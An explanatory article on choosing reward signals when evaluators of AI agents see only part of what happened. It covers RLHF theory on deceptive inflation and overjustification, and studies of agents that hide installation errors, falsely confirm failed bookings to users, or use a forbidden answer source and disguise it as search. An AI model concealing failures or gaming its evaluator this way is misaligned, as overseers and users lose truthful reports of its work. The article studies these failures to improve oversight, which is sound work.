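# Choosing evaluation signals for training AI agents under partial observability

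## What is an evaluation signal, and who sees what?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, an evaluator (a person, program or model) assigns a reward for what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it acts more often in the ways that received high rewards. Developers now use this method to train language models that browse the web, write software and operate desktop programs. An evaluation signal is an observation, or a score computed from observations, that the evaluator uses to set the reward.

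An AI agent's evaluator seldom sees everything that happened during a task. It may have only a few screenshots from a hundred-step task, or only the agent's own account of what happened, and must still produce a score. Which observations it should use depends first on what each party can see.

### The decision process

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step t the environment is in some state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy. A reward function R attaches a number to each state. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

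G = R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + … + γ^T R(s_T)

Here T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

In many real settings the agent cannot observe the state directly. The partially observable version of the model adds an observation function, which specifies what a party sees in each state, or how probable each observation is if there is noise. This version goes back to Karl Johan Åström in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. In the simplest case the function is deterministic, o = O(s), but two different states may still produce the same observation. The agent can act on its latest observation alone, which *On Zero-Shot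 Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) calls the naïve case, or on the whole history of its observations and actions, from which it can estimate the state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of WebArena, a set of test websites for web agents, where the agent sees only the focused tab or a limited part of the page and has to infer the rest of the site from what it has already visited.

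Partial observability became important when language models began to act as agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) compares the older and newer kinds of training. When developers tune a chatbot on people's preferences between answers, each episode has a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The model sees the whole state. An agent that calls tools or clicks through a program takes many steps in an environment that changes as it works, and at each step it sees only an observation, O(s_t), rather than the full state s_t.

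### A file to edit and save

In the textbook model, the agent receives a reward computed from the true state. In practice, an evaluator has to compute the reward from what it observes, and its observation function may differ from the agent's.

Suppose a user asks an agent to open a text file, change the day of a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and save the file. The state includes the text in the editor's window and the text on the disk, which can differ. The user wants "Thursday" on the disk. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated checking for computer-using agents, lists unsaved edits as one way a run can look successful but fail. It also separates observations of the task's state from records of what the agent intended or claimed. We can use this distinction to sort the four obvious sources of evidence in this example.

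| Observation | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot after the last action | The editor's window shows "Thursday" | Whether the disk holds the same text |
| Action log | The agent typed the word and pressed the save shortcut | Whether either action took effect |
| Closing message | The agent claims that it saved the file | Whether the claim is true |
| Read of the file on disk | The saved text contains "Thursday" | Whether the agent put it there in this attempt, and what else it changed |

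Even the disk read does not show, on its own, whether the file changed. If the file already contained "Thursday" before the agent began, the final state would look the same, so checking for a change also requires a copy of the earlier state. The evaluator also has to read the right file. Sun and colleagues note that a request to save a note does not specify which directory the application keeps its notes in.

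A screenshot's timing also matters, because one taken just before the save command shows an intention to save but can't show the command's effect. For this task, though, the disk read is closest to what the user cares about, and an evaluator without access to the disk has to work from the other three signals.

### Four cases

There are four combinations, since each of the two observers either sees the state or doesn't. "Sees the state" is an idealisation in all four, because an observer only needs to see the facts on which the true reward depends.

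Both parties may see the state, as in chess, where the whole position is on the board. Preference tuning of a chatbot on single answers comes close, because the model and the rater see the same prompt and answer. But full access does not guarantee a correct judgement. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where a reader can see every line and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

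Sometimes only the agent sees the state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on this case, with a policy that observes everything and a human who gives feedback based only on partial observations. Its real-world example is ChatGPT with web browsing. The model reads pages that the user never sees, the user rates the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback. In a second example, an agent installing software from a command line can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log that the human reads. Both agents see relevant facts that their evaluators don't, though neither sees everything, as the theory assumes.

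The reverse case, in which only the evaluator sees the state, is common where developers control the machine the agent works on. Sun and colleagues ran their checker on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, with administrator access to the emulated phone. The checker could read any file or database that the benchmark's official evaluator could, while the agent worked through the phone's interface. They were testing checkers and did not train an agent, but a developer could use the same reads to set a reward. Training in simulation can have a similar asymmetry. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes settings in which the true state is available during training as "privileged information", but the finished policy must act without it. One approach is to train a policy on the full state, then use it to derive a second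 policy that needs only the observations.

Finally, sometimes neither the agent nor the evaluator can see the state. A web agent sees one tab at a time. An evaluator model that reads screenshots of the run sees at most what the agent saw, and often less. OSReward, a collection of recorded computer tasks with human labels, gives the judging model only the last five frames by default. In the file example, if the agent and the evaluator both rely on the same screenshots, neither can check what is on the disk. This is probably the usual situation for computer-using agents outside purpose-built test environments, since ordinary websites and commercial applications don't give access to the machine's state. The agent may then be honestly mistaken when it reports success, and the evaluator has no better information to correct it.

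### How evaluators turn observations into reward

The oldest of the methods in wide use asks people to compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The usual model of such choices, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, assumes that the person prefers the first trajectory with probability

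P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_1 − G_2)))

where G_1 and G_2 are the two returns and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1, equal returns give a coin toss, and an advantage of 2 gives the better clip an 88% chance. A person who sees the whole state and chooses by this rule supplies, over enough comparisons, all the information that training needs. Lang and colleagues restate a result of 2023 by which the choice probabilities fix the return function up to an added constant, and a constant does not change which policy is best.

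People are too slow to score every step of training, so developers use the human comparisons to train a reward model. This second network is fitted so that its scores best explain the human choices, and those scores then serve as the reward. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model extrapolated from the human feedback to score the other 99.9% of interactions. DeepMind (2017) reported that when human feedback stopped early, the reward model could overestimate the reward in situations that no one had rated, and one agent settled into hitting the ball back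 and forth without ever winning or losing a point.

A program can check the agent's work without a human. It may compare an answer with a known solution, run tests on code, or open the edited file and look for "Thursday". The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Zhang and colleagues give a more general form, in which the agent receives one reward for completing the task, smaller ones for progress at individual steps, and zero otherwise. Outcome reward is given for reaching the goal, and process reward for how well the agent carried out the steps. A program check can be exact but still check the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues found that scripts could look for the result in the wrong place when a model had written them without first inspecting the application.

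The remaining kind is the model judge, a language model or vision-language model that reads a record of the attempt. The simplest version takes the instruction and some screenshots in a single call and returns a verdict or a score, which becomes the reward. Other versions first break the task into a checklist or a series of milestones. The checker that Sun and colleagues built chooses what to inspect and can abstain, meaning it gives no verdict, when the evidence is inconclusive. Program checks and model judges are both verifiers, and both can accept a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative).

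### The robot hand

An early and often retold failure of human comparison comes from the same project. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described it in OpenAI's announcement post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang and Forré add that the scene was simulated, the object was a ball, and the evaluators were only sometimes fooled.

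Because a flat picture does not show depth, a hand holding the ball can look much like a hand some way in front of it, and a person who mistakes the second for the first will reward the wrong behaviour. The agent did not have to intend any deception, since training strengthened whatever earned good ratings. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This changed the evaluator's observation function and left the learning algorithm as it was.

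The case is weak evidence because it is only a short account with an animation and includes no count of how often people were fooled. But it does establish that the failure can arise in an ordinary training run without anyone trying to cause it.

### Belief

An evaluator that cannot see the state has to judge by its belief, which is a probability distribution over hidden states given what it has observed. When it makes a new observation, it should update its belief using Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

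Take the edited file again, with invented numbers. From past runs the evaluator thinks it 60% likely that the agent saved the file. The final screenshot shows no "unsaved changes" mark in the editor's title bar. Suppose the mark is absent in 95% of runs where the agent saved the file, and in 30% of runs where it did not (the window may be too narrow to display it). The two products are 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so the new belief that the file is on the disk is

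0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12) ≈ 0.83

The agent's closing message is far less informative. If the agent announces success in 98% of good runs and 90% of bad ones, the same calculation raises the evaluator's estimate that the run was good from 60% to 62%. An observation is more informative the more its probability differs between the states the evaluator needs to distinguish.

If a saved file is worth 1 and an unsaved one 0, the evaluator who has seen the screenshot expects a reward of 0.83, whether or not the file was saved. Lang and colleagues apply this to human comparisons. They keep the choice rule given earlier, but replace each true return with the return that the person expects under their belief, which now covers whole sequences of states. Under this rule, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two runs that look identical on screen, even if only one of them saved the file, and collecting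 more comparisons of the same kind does not help. Lang and Forré doubt that people carry distributions over entire sequences, and think it more realistic that they judge by a few broad features of what happened.

Lang and colleagues note that to reach such a belief by Bayes' rule, a person would need to know how the environment works, how states produce observations, and what sort of policy is likely to have produced the run. Training changes the policy, so the 30% in the example, which describes past agents, may not hold for later ones. If a later agent learned to keep the title bar out of view whenever it had not saved, the mark would be missing from nearly all failed runs as well, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from its absence. An evaluator who still used the old figure would keep crediting those runs with 0.83. This is one way to produce what Lang and colleagues call deceptive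 inflation, in which the agent earns more reward by raising the evaluator's overestimate of its return.

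## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for what the evaluator sees?

An agent rewarded for what the evaluator sees learns to produce observations that suggest good results to the evaluator, whether or not the results are good. Lang and colleagues analyzed the consequences mathematically, and other researchers have trained language models with evaluators that lack some of the facts.

### Apparent return and true return

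Lang and colleagues assume nearly ideal conditions for RLHF. Their evaluator follows the Boltzmann choice rule, developers collect unlimited comparisons, and the training algorithm finds an optimal policy for the inferred return function. The evaluator's only limitation is that it sees O(s), the sequence of observations that a trajectory s produces, instead of s itself.

Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory s′ after seeing those observations. The return that s appears to have is the evaluator's average over everything that might have happened:

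G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories s′. The average of G_obs over the trajectories that a policy π produces is the policy's apparent return, J_obs(π). The average of G over the same trajectories is its true return, J(π).

Standard RLHF does not account for the person's beliefs. It treats each choice as a comparison of true returns, so it recovers G_obs (up to an added constant) instead of G. Lang and Forré point out that in this naive version the reward model receives whole trajectories during training, which may include facts the person could not see. But it is fitted to the person's choices, which do not depend on those hidden facts, so training does not teach it to score a hidden failure below a hidden success.

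Lang and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF treats as optimal are those with the highest J_obs. The same holds for direct preference optimization, a common alternative that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Two errors and two failures

An evaluator can think a trajectory better than it was or worse than it was. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error and the underestimation error of a trajectory as

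E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of the two is above zero for any trajectory, and E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories, and writing Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for the averages, gives an identity on which everything else in this theory rests:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

An agent can earn more reward by doing better work, by increasing the evaluator's overestimates of its work, or by reducing the evaluator's underestimates. Developers want only the better work, although reducing underestimates is harmless if it doesn't make the work worse.

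Both harmful cases are defined relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ but also a lower J. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. Instead, the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, which leaves the advisor better informed but is a worse use of the time.

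Intention is not part of either definition. A policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without containing a false statement or any representation of the evaluator.

### Why at least one failure must occur

Suppose a policy π* is best by true return but not by apparent return, and a policy π_obs is best by apparent return but not by true return. Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

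1. By the choice of the two policies, J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*) and J(π*) > J(π_obs).
2. Both gaps are positive, so their sum is too: [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)] > 0.
3. Regroup the four terms by policy: [J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] > 0.
4. Replace each bracket using the identity, then regroup again: [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.
5. Two numbers with a positive sum can't both be zero or less. If the first bracket is positive, π_obs has more overestimation and a higher apparent return, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has less underestimation and a lower true return, which is overjustification.

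*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. For the evaluator to score π_obs at least as high as π*, its net error in favour of π_obs must exceed its net error in favour of π* by at least the true return that π_obs gives up.

Steps 1 to 5 of the proof hold for any apparent return, including one from an evaluator who saw everything but was tired, rushed or out of their depth. Partial observability comes in earlier, as the reason J_obs and J differ. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular failure came from missing observations or from poor judgement, and we need experiments for that. There is also no failure if the policy with the highest apparent return has the highest true return.

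The claim that RLHF maximises J_obs exactly requires deterministic observations. With noisy observations, the choice frequencies are averages over several possible views, and because the choice rule is nonlinear, the average return cannot be recovered from the average frequency. The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that observations depend only on the state, so the agent can affect them only by changing the state. It does not cover an agent that can change what the evaluator sees in other ways, such as by telling the evaluator how things went, and that case needs separate treatment. Lang and colleagues admit that real people do not follow the Boltzmann rule, but they regard it as an optimistic assumption and expect results in practice to be at least as bad.

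In general, an evaluator can't make standard RLHF find the best policy by answering the comparisons more cleverly. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, a, b and c, each leading to an end state of the same name, except that c has a small probability of leading to state a instead. The evaluator can't distinguish state b from state c. If the learned reward for their shared observation is higher than the reward for a, the agent picks b, because b always produces that observation, and if it is lower, the agent picks a. The agent therefore never picks c, even when c is the best action, whatever answers the evaluator gives.

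Other small examples in the same paper show that RLHF can select an action that is better than it looks but still a mistake, because the evaluator marks down a superior action that produces the same observations as a disaster. RLHF can also select an action that the evaluator overrates but that is still the best one available. Finding that people overrate a trained agent is therefore not enough to show that training chose the wrong policy.

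### The hidden error message

The main worked example is the earlier one of an agent that discards error messages while installing software. The agent's task is to install the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the card. The evaluator sees only a log file. Installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator would subtract a further penalty r if it learned that the agent had hidden a failure.

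Once the driver is in place, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command suffix that discards error messages. Successes still appear in the log when the suffix is used. Let p be the probability that the installation succeeds.

Suppose the log shows the driver and then nothing. Either the agent stopped there, with a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, with a return of 1 − 5 − r = −4 − r. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

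(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that shows in the log is worth −4, and the evaluator knows it. The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so hiding errors earns more reward exactly when 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which rearranges to

h < 5 / (5 + r)

The threshold does not depend on the success probability. With r = 1 it is 5/6, so an evaluator who thinks it 80% likely that a silent log conceals a failure will still, on balance, train the agent to conceal failures. This happens because stopping in good time is worth so much more than a visible failure that even a 20% chance of it gives a silent log the higher expected score. The threshold falls as the evaluator judges hiding more harshly, to 50% with r = 5 and 20% with r = 20.

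The returns for p = 0.5 and r = 1 are as follows. Policies that skip the driver do worse on every measure than the best policy listed.

| After installing the driver | True return | Apparent return at h = 0.5 | Apparent return at h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates that policy's return by 1.5 on average and does not overestimate the return of honest logging. The choice lowers true return by 0.5. A suspicion of 0.9 is above the threshold, so RLHF selects honest logging, which also has the highest true return.

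Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a synthetic evaluator, a program that assigns choice probabilities based on a fixed belief. They fitted a reward model to its choices over 28 pairs of trajectories, computed the best policy for that reward model, and repeated this for a range of suspicion levels and penalties. In every case, the policy switched where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how suspicious real evaluators are or whether a stable number can describe their suspicion.

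### When suspicion does the damage

Evaluators should not always assume the worst about silent logs, although the table might suggest that they should. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, because an attempt with normal logging has an expected return of 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5. But an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 sees the driver line followed by silence and values it at −4.4. The attempt with normal logging now has the highest apparent return of the three because its errors are visible, so RLHF selects it, even though its true expected return is 3.5 lower than that of stopping.

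No other level of suspicion would have helped the evaluator. When p is below 1/3, stopping is the right policy, but discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it produces either the same log or a visible success. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make either the hidden attempt or the visible one, depending on h, and never to stop.

The second installation example is mainly about overjustification. The agent has installed Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer prints only errors, so a success is silent. A "verbose" option also prints a long record of a success, which the evaluator would rather not read. If rewards are counted from the point where Python is installed, the paper's formulas correspond to 5 for a success, −1 for a failure, and a deduction of r for a verbose success. Let t be the evaluator's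 trust, the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log shows nothing after the Python line.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the true returns are 2 for installing NumPy quietly, 1.5 for installing it verbosely, and 0 for stopping. The apparent returns are

- install quietly: 0.5 × 5t − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5t − 0.5
- install verbosely: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- stop: 5t

Stopping overtakes verbose installation when 5t > 1.5, or t > 0.3. In general, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5. An evaluator with less trust than this gets a long log they did not want and loses 0.5. An evaluator with more trust credits the agent for an installation it never attempted and loses 2. This second outcome is deceptive inflation. At t = 0.9 it is also overjustification, because the evaluator slightly underestimates the quiet installer but does not underestimate an agent that does nothing.

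The quiet installation never scores highest, because 2.5t − 0.5 is below 5t at every level of trust. The evaluator sees its failures but not its successes, while an agent that stops never risks a visible failure. Changing the evaluator's level of trust only replaces one bad policy with another. Logging a short line on success would remove the ambiguity. In the synthetic tests of this example, the selected policy again matched the theory except in four settings, where the formula predicted stopping but the agent logged verbosely.

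Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs. This recovered the best policy in three of four test settings. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine the return.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

Both examples go wrong because the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs = J for every policy if the evaluator knows which policy produced a trajectory, knows how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule.

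This follows from the law of total expectation. If the evaluator knows the policy, their belief after each observation is the correct conditional distribution over trajectories. Averaging the conditional expected returns over the observations the policy produces gives the policy's overall expected return. The evaluator may misjudge single trajectories, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel. They could even estimate the policy's expected return without observing anything, from what they know about it.

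In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always attempts the installation and discards errors is certain that a silent log means a failure. Their suspicion is 1, the silent log is worth −5, and the policy's apparent return is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same as its true return. For an agent known to stop after the driver, suspicion is 0 and the apparent return is 1. Honest logging, at 3.5, then has the highest apparent return and the highest true return.

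Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, which seems right, since someone who knew the policy well enough to predict its returns would have little need for feedback on its trajectories. But the result shows that the fault lies in the evaluator's beliefs, because even very poor observations do no harm to the average if the beliefs built on them keep up with changes in the agent's policy.

### Evaluators short of time

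*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with real people. The researchers trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without being told which was which.

For the questions, 35 evaluators each had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. For the programs, ten students each had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The team rewarded the question-answering model using either a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments or one fitted to general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest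 tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

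The answers and programs were hardly more often correct than before training. The evaluators had not reduced their effort. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often.

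Apparent return rose while true return stayed flat, so the evaluators' net error must have grown. The evaluators had the whole passage, or the whole program and a way to run it, but they lacked time and perhaps skill, so this is not a clean case of missing observations. The programming reward is closer to a partial view, since it was based only on each program's behaviour on two inputs.

A later re-examination has weakened the question-answering half of the evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without ever receiving the passage. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it, according to a check with GPT-4o. In the researchers' rerun of the original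 set-up, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time. For most questions, neither the agent nor the training evaluator could see the facts that determined the answer, so it is unsurprising that training improved the arguments but not the answers.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model with a context window long enough to hold it, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while true accuracy falls, disappeared. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking did not return.

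This last run is the most useful one here because it changes only what the two models could see. It indicates that the missing text accounts for most of the failure to learn correct answers, but does not by itself lower accuracy. It does not rule out deceptive inflation, which requires only that overestimation and reward both grow, and can happen without any change in accuracy. The re-examination covers only one of three settings and includes no human evaluators, and the team lacked the computing budget to separate the effect of the newer model from that of the added reasoning. The original study's first author told them that the reward models' limited view was deliberate, and modelled on earlier work in which human judges also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction. They do not dispute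 that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training. That seems right for the question-answering results.

### A failed booking

A cleaner test would give the evaluator plenty of time and an easy judgement to make, but hide one relevant fact. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a test close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the chatbot's booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's messages, not its use of the tool.

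A second language model played the user and gave the feedback. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training that almost always behaved well in this task before the new training. In each round, the team collected conversations, marked the ones that the simulated users had rated especially high or low, and used those marks to train the chatbot. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error.

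Within a few rounds, the chatbot had largely stopped mentioning that the booking had failed. It told users that the booking had gone through and got good ratings from people who could not see that this was false. In other conversations it asked for more details as if it had never called the tool, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

The false confirmation is a nearly textbook case of deceptive inflation. It works like discarding an error message, except that the agent makes its claim in words, and the theory of Lang and colleagues does not cover verbal claims. The evaluator did not need more time or skill to catch it, since anyone who saw the tool's reply would know that the booking had failed. Talking the user out of the trip is different because it changes what the user wants.

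Williams and colleagues did not run the same training with users who could see the tool's output, so attributing the result to the missing observation relies on the experiment's design rather than a comparison. The user was also a language model, and real customers may not be as ready to punish bad news. The team's other environments, in which chatbots learned to flatter users or encourage harmful habits, depend on users' weaknesses and do not test the effect of hidden state.

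In the booking case, a real customer would also discover the error later, at the airport if not before, and feedback collected then would be very different. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem of delayed consequences from partial observability. In the setting of Lang and colleagues, the user's utility is confined to the interaction itself, whereas *RLHS* addresses people who mispredict what will happen to them afterwards. The booking case involves both problems, since the error is already part of the hidden state when the user gives the rating, but it affects the user later.

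### A forbidden source of answers

In their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues used no human evaluators during training. In their SearchQA environment, an agent answers factual questions using a search tool. It also has access to a source of correct answers that it is forbidden to use. The basic training run rewards only task performance, so the evaluator sees the outcome but not how the agent reached it.

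| Model | Forbidden source used, before → after | Correct without it, before → after | Used and passed off as search, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 15.8% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 27.6% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% |

All three models went from almost never breaking the rule to almost always breaking it, and lost whatever ability they had to succeed honestly. In most cases they did not claim to have found the result by ordinary search, and they had no need to, since the reward did not depend on how they described their work. If the developer values correct answers found by legitimate means, this is deceptive inflation even when the agent conceals nothing.

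This experiment isolates the effect of missing observations better than the others described here, because the missing fact is an entry in the agent's record that takes no skill to interpret, and the evaluator was under no time pressure. Li and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty from a second model that read the full trajectory and was trained to catch violations. Use of the forbidden source then fell to 0.0% for all three models, and correct answers without it rose to between 38% and 47%. This result supports the same interpretation, although the second setup added a penalty and an adapting opponent as well as access to the full trajectory. The environment is also artificial, since few developers would deliberately leave the answer key within reach and reward only the answers.

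Li and colleagues' results show training for task success driving deception to nearly 100% only in SearchQA, though they write that this happened in all their tasks. In a shopping environment with two restricted tools, use of those tools fell during training from 5.2 to 1.0 times per episode for Gemma and by smaller amounts for the Qwen models, though almost no purchase succeeded without them before or after training. In role-playing conversations, where the agent had a misaligned goal or a past mistake to admit or conceal, the rate of deception rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma but fell from 81% to 77% for Qwen3-4B and from 69% to 31% for Qwen3-8B. Reward rose for all three models. Perhaps candid answers can also score well with the reward model in these conversations, whereas in SearchQA no alternative could match a source that was always right.

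## When is an extra observation worth using in the reward?

Li and colleagues could show their second model the full trajectory, but developers can't always do that. Every added observation takes resources to collect and interpret, so developers need a way to choose which ones to use. Statisticians worked out in the 1950s which observations help someone who only has to make a decision. Economists later asked which ones an employer should use to set a worker's pay. That problem is closer to training, because the pay rule changes how the worker behaves, as the reward does for an agent.

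### Garbled signals

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines signal A as more informative than signal B if a decision-maker can do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision and the stakes. This is a demanding standard, but a theorem removes the need to check every possible decision. A is at least as informative as B exactly when someone could produce B from A by adding randomness, which makes B a garbled version of A (QuantEcon, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*). *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved this equivalence without limiting the number of outcomes.

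In the file-editing example, someone who has read the disk can imitate the "unsaved changes" mark without looking at the screen. They use the same rates as before, reporting the mark absent with probability 0.95 if the disk holds the new text and 0.30 if it doesn't. Nobody can recover the disk's contents from the mark. The disk read is therefore at least as useful as the mark for every decision that depends only on whether the agent saved the file.

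Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose a lenient check accepts 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, a strict check accepts 70% and 5%, and 60% of runs are good. If accepting a good run gains 1 and accepting a bad run loses 1, the lenient check is worth 0.57 − 0.12 = 0.45 per run and the strict one 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40. If accepting a bad run loses 3, the figures become 0.21 and 0.36, and the strict check is better. Neither check is a garbled version of the other, so the choice depends on how much harm a false positive does. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two weaker rankings that can compare more pairs of signals but apply to fewer kinds of decision.

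An extra observation can't hurt this kind of decision-maker, who can always ignore it, as long as they interpret it correctly and using it doesn't change the state. Training breaks the second condition because the agent adapts its behavior to the reward, as with the agent that learns to keep its title bar out of view.

### Information about what the agent did

In the economists' version, a principal hires an agent whose effort the principal can't see. The principal observes an outcome x, which depends on effort and luck, and pays the agent according to x. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a further signal y would let the two of them write a better contract. His answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that y has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x already carries. In symbols, y is worthless when the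 joint probability of the two signals given action a splits into

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

so that the action appears only in a factor that does not involve y.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, shows why with just two effort levels, low (L) and high (H). The best payment s for outcome x satisfies

1 / u′(s) = λ + μ × (1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x))

where u is the agent's utility from money and λ and μ are positive constants. For a risk-averse agent the left side rises with pay, so the agent earns more for outcomes that are relatively more likely under high effort. When y is available, the ratio becomes f_L(x, y) / f_H(x, y). If the ratio changes with y, the payment should too. If it doesn't, paying on y only exposes the agent to more risk.

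His example is burglary insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thief takes. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the amount stolen gives no further information about the precautions. In the file task, if the evaluator has read the disk before and after the attempt, a screenshot gives no further information about whether the agent saved the change. The action log is still informative because it may show that the agent also deleted another file.

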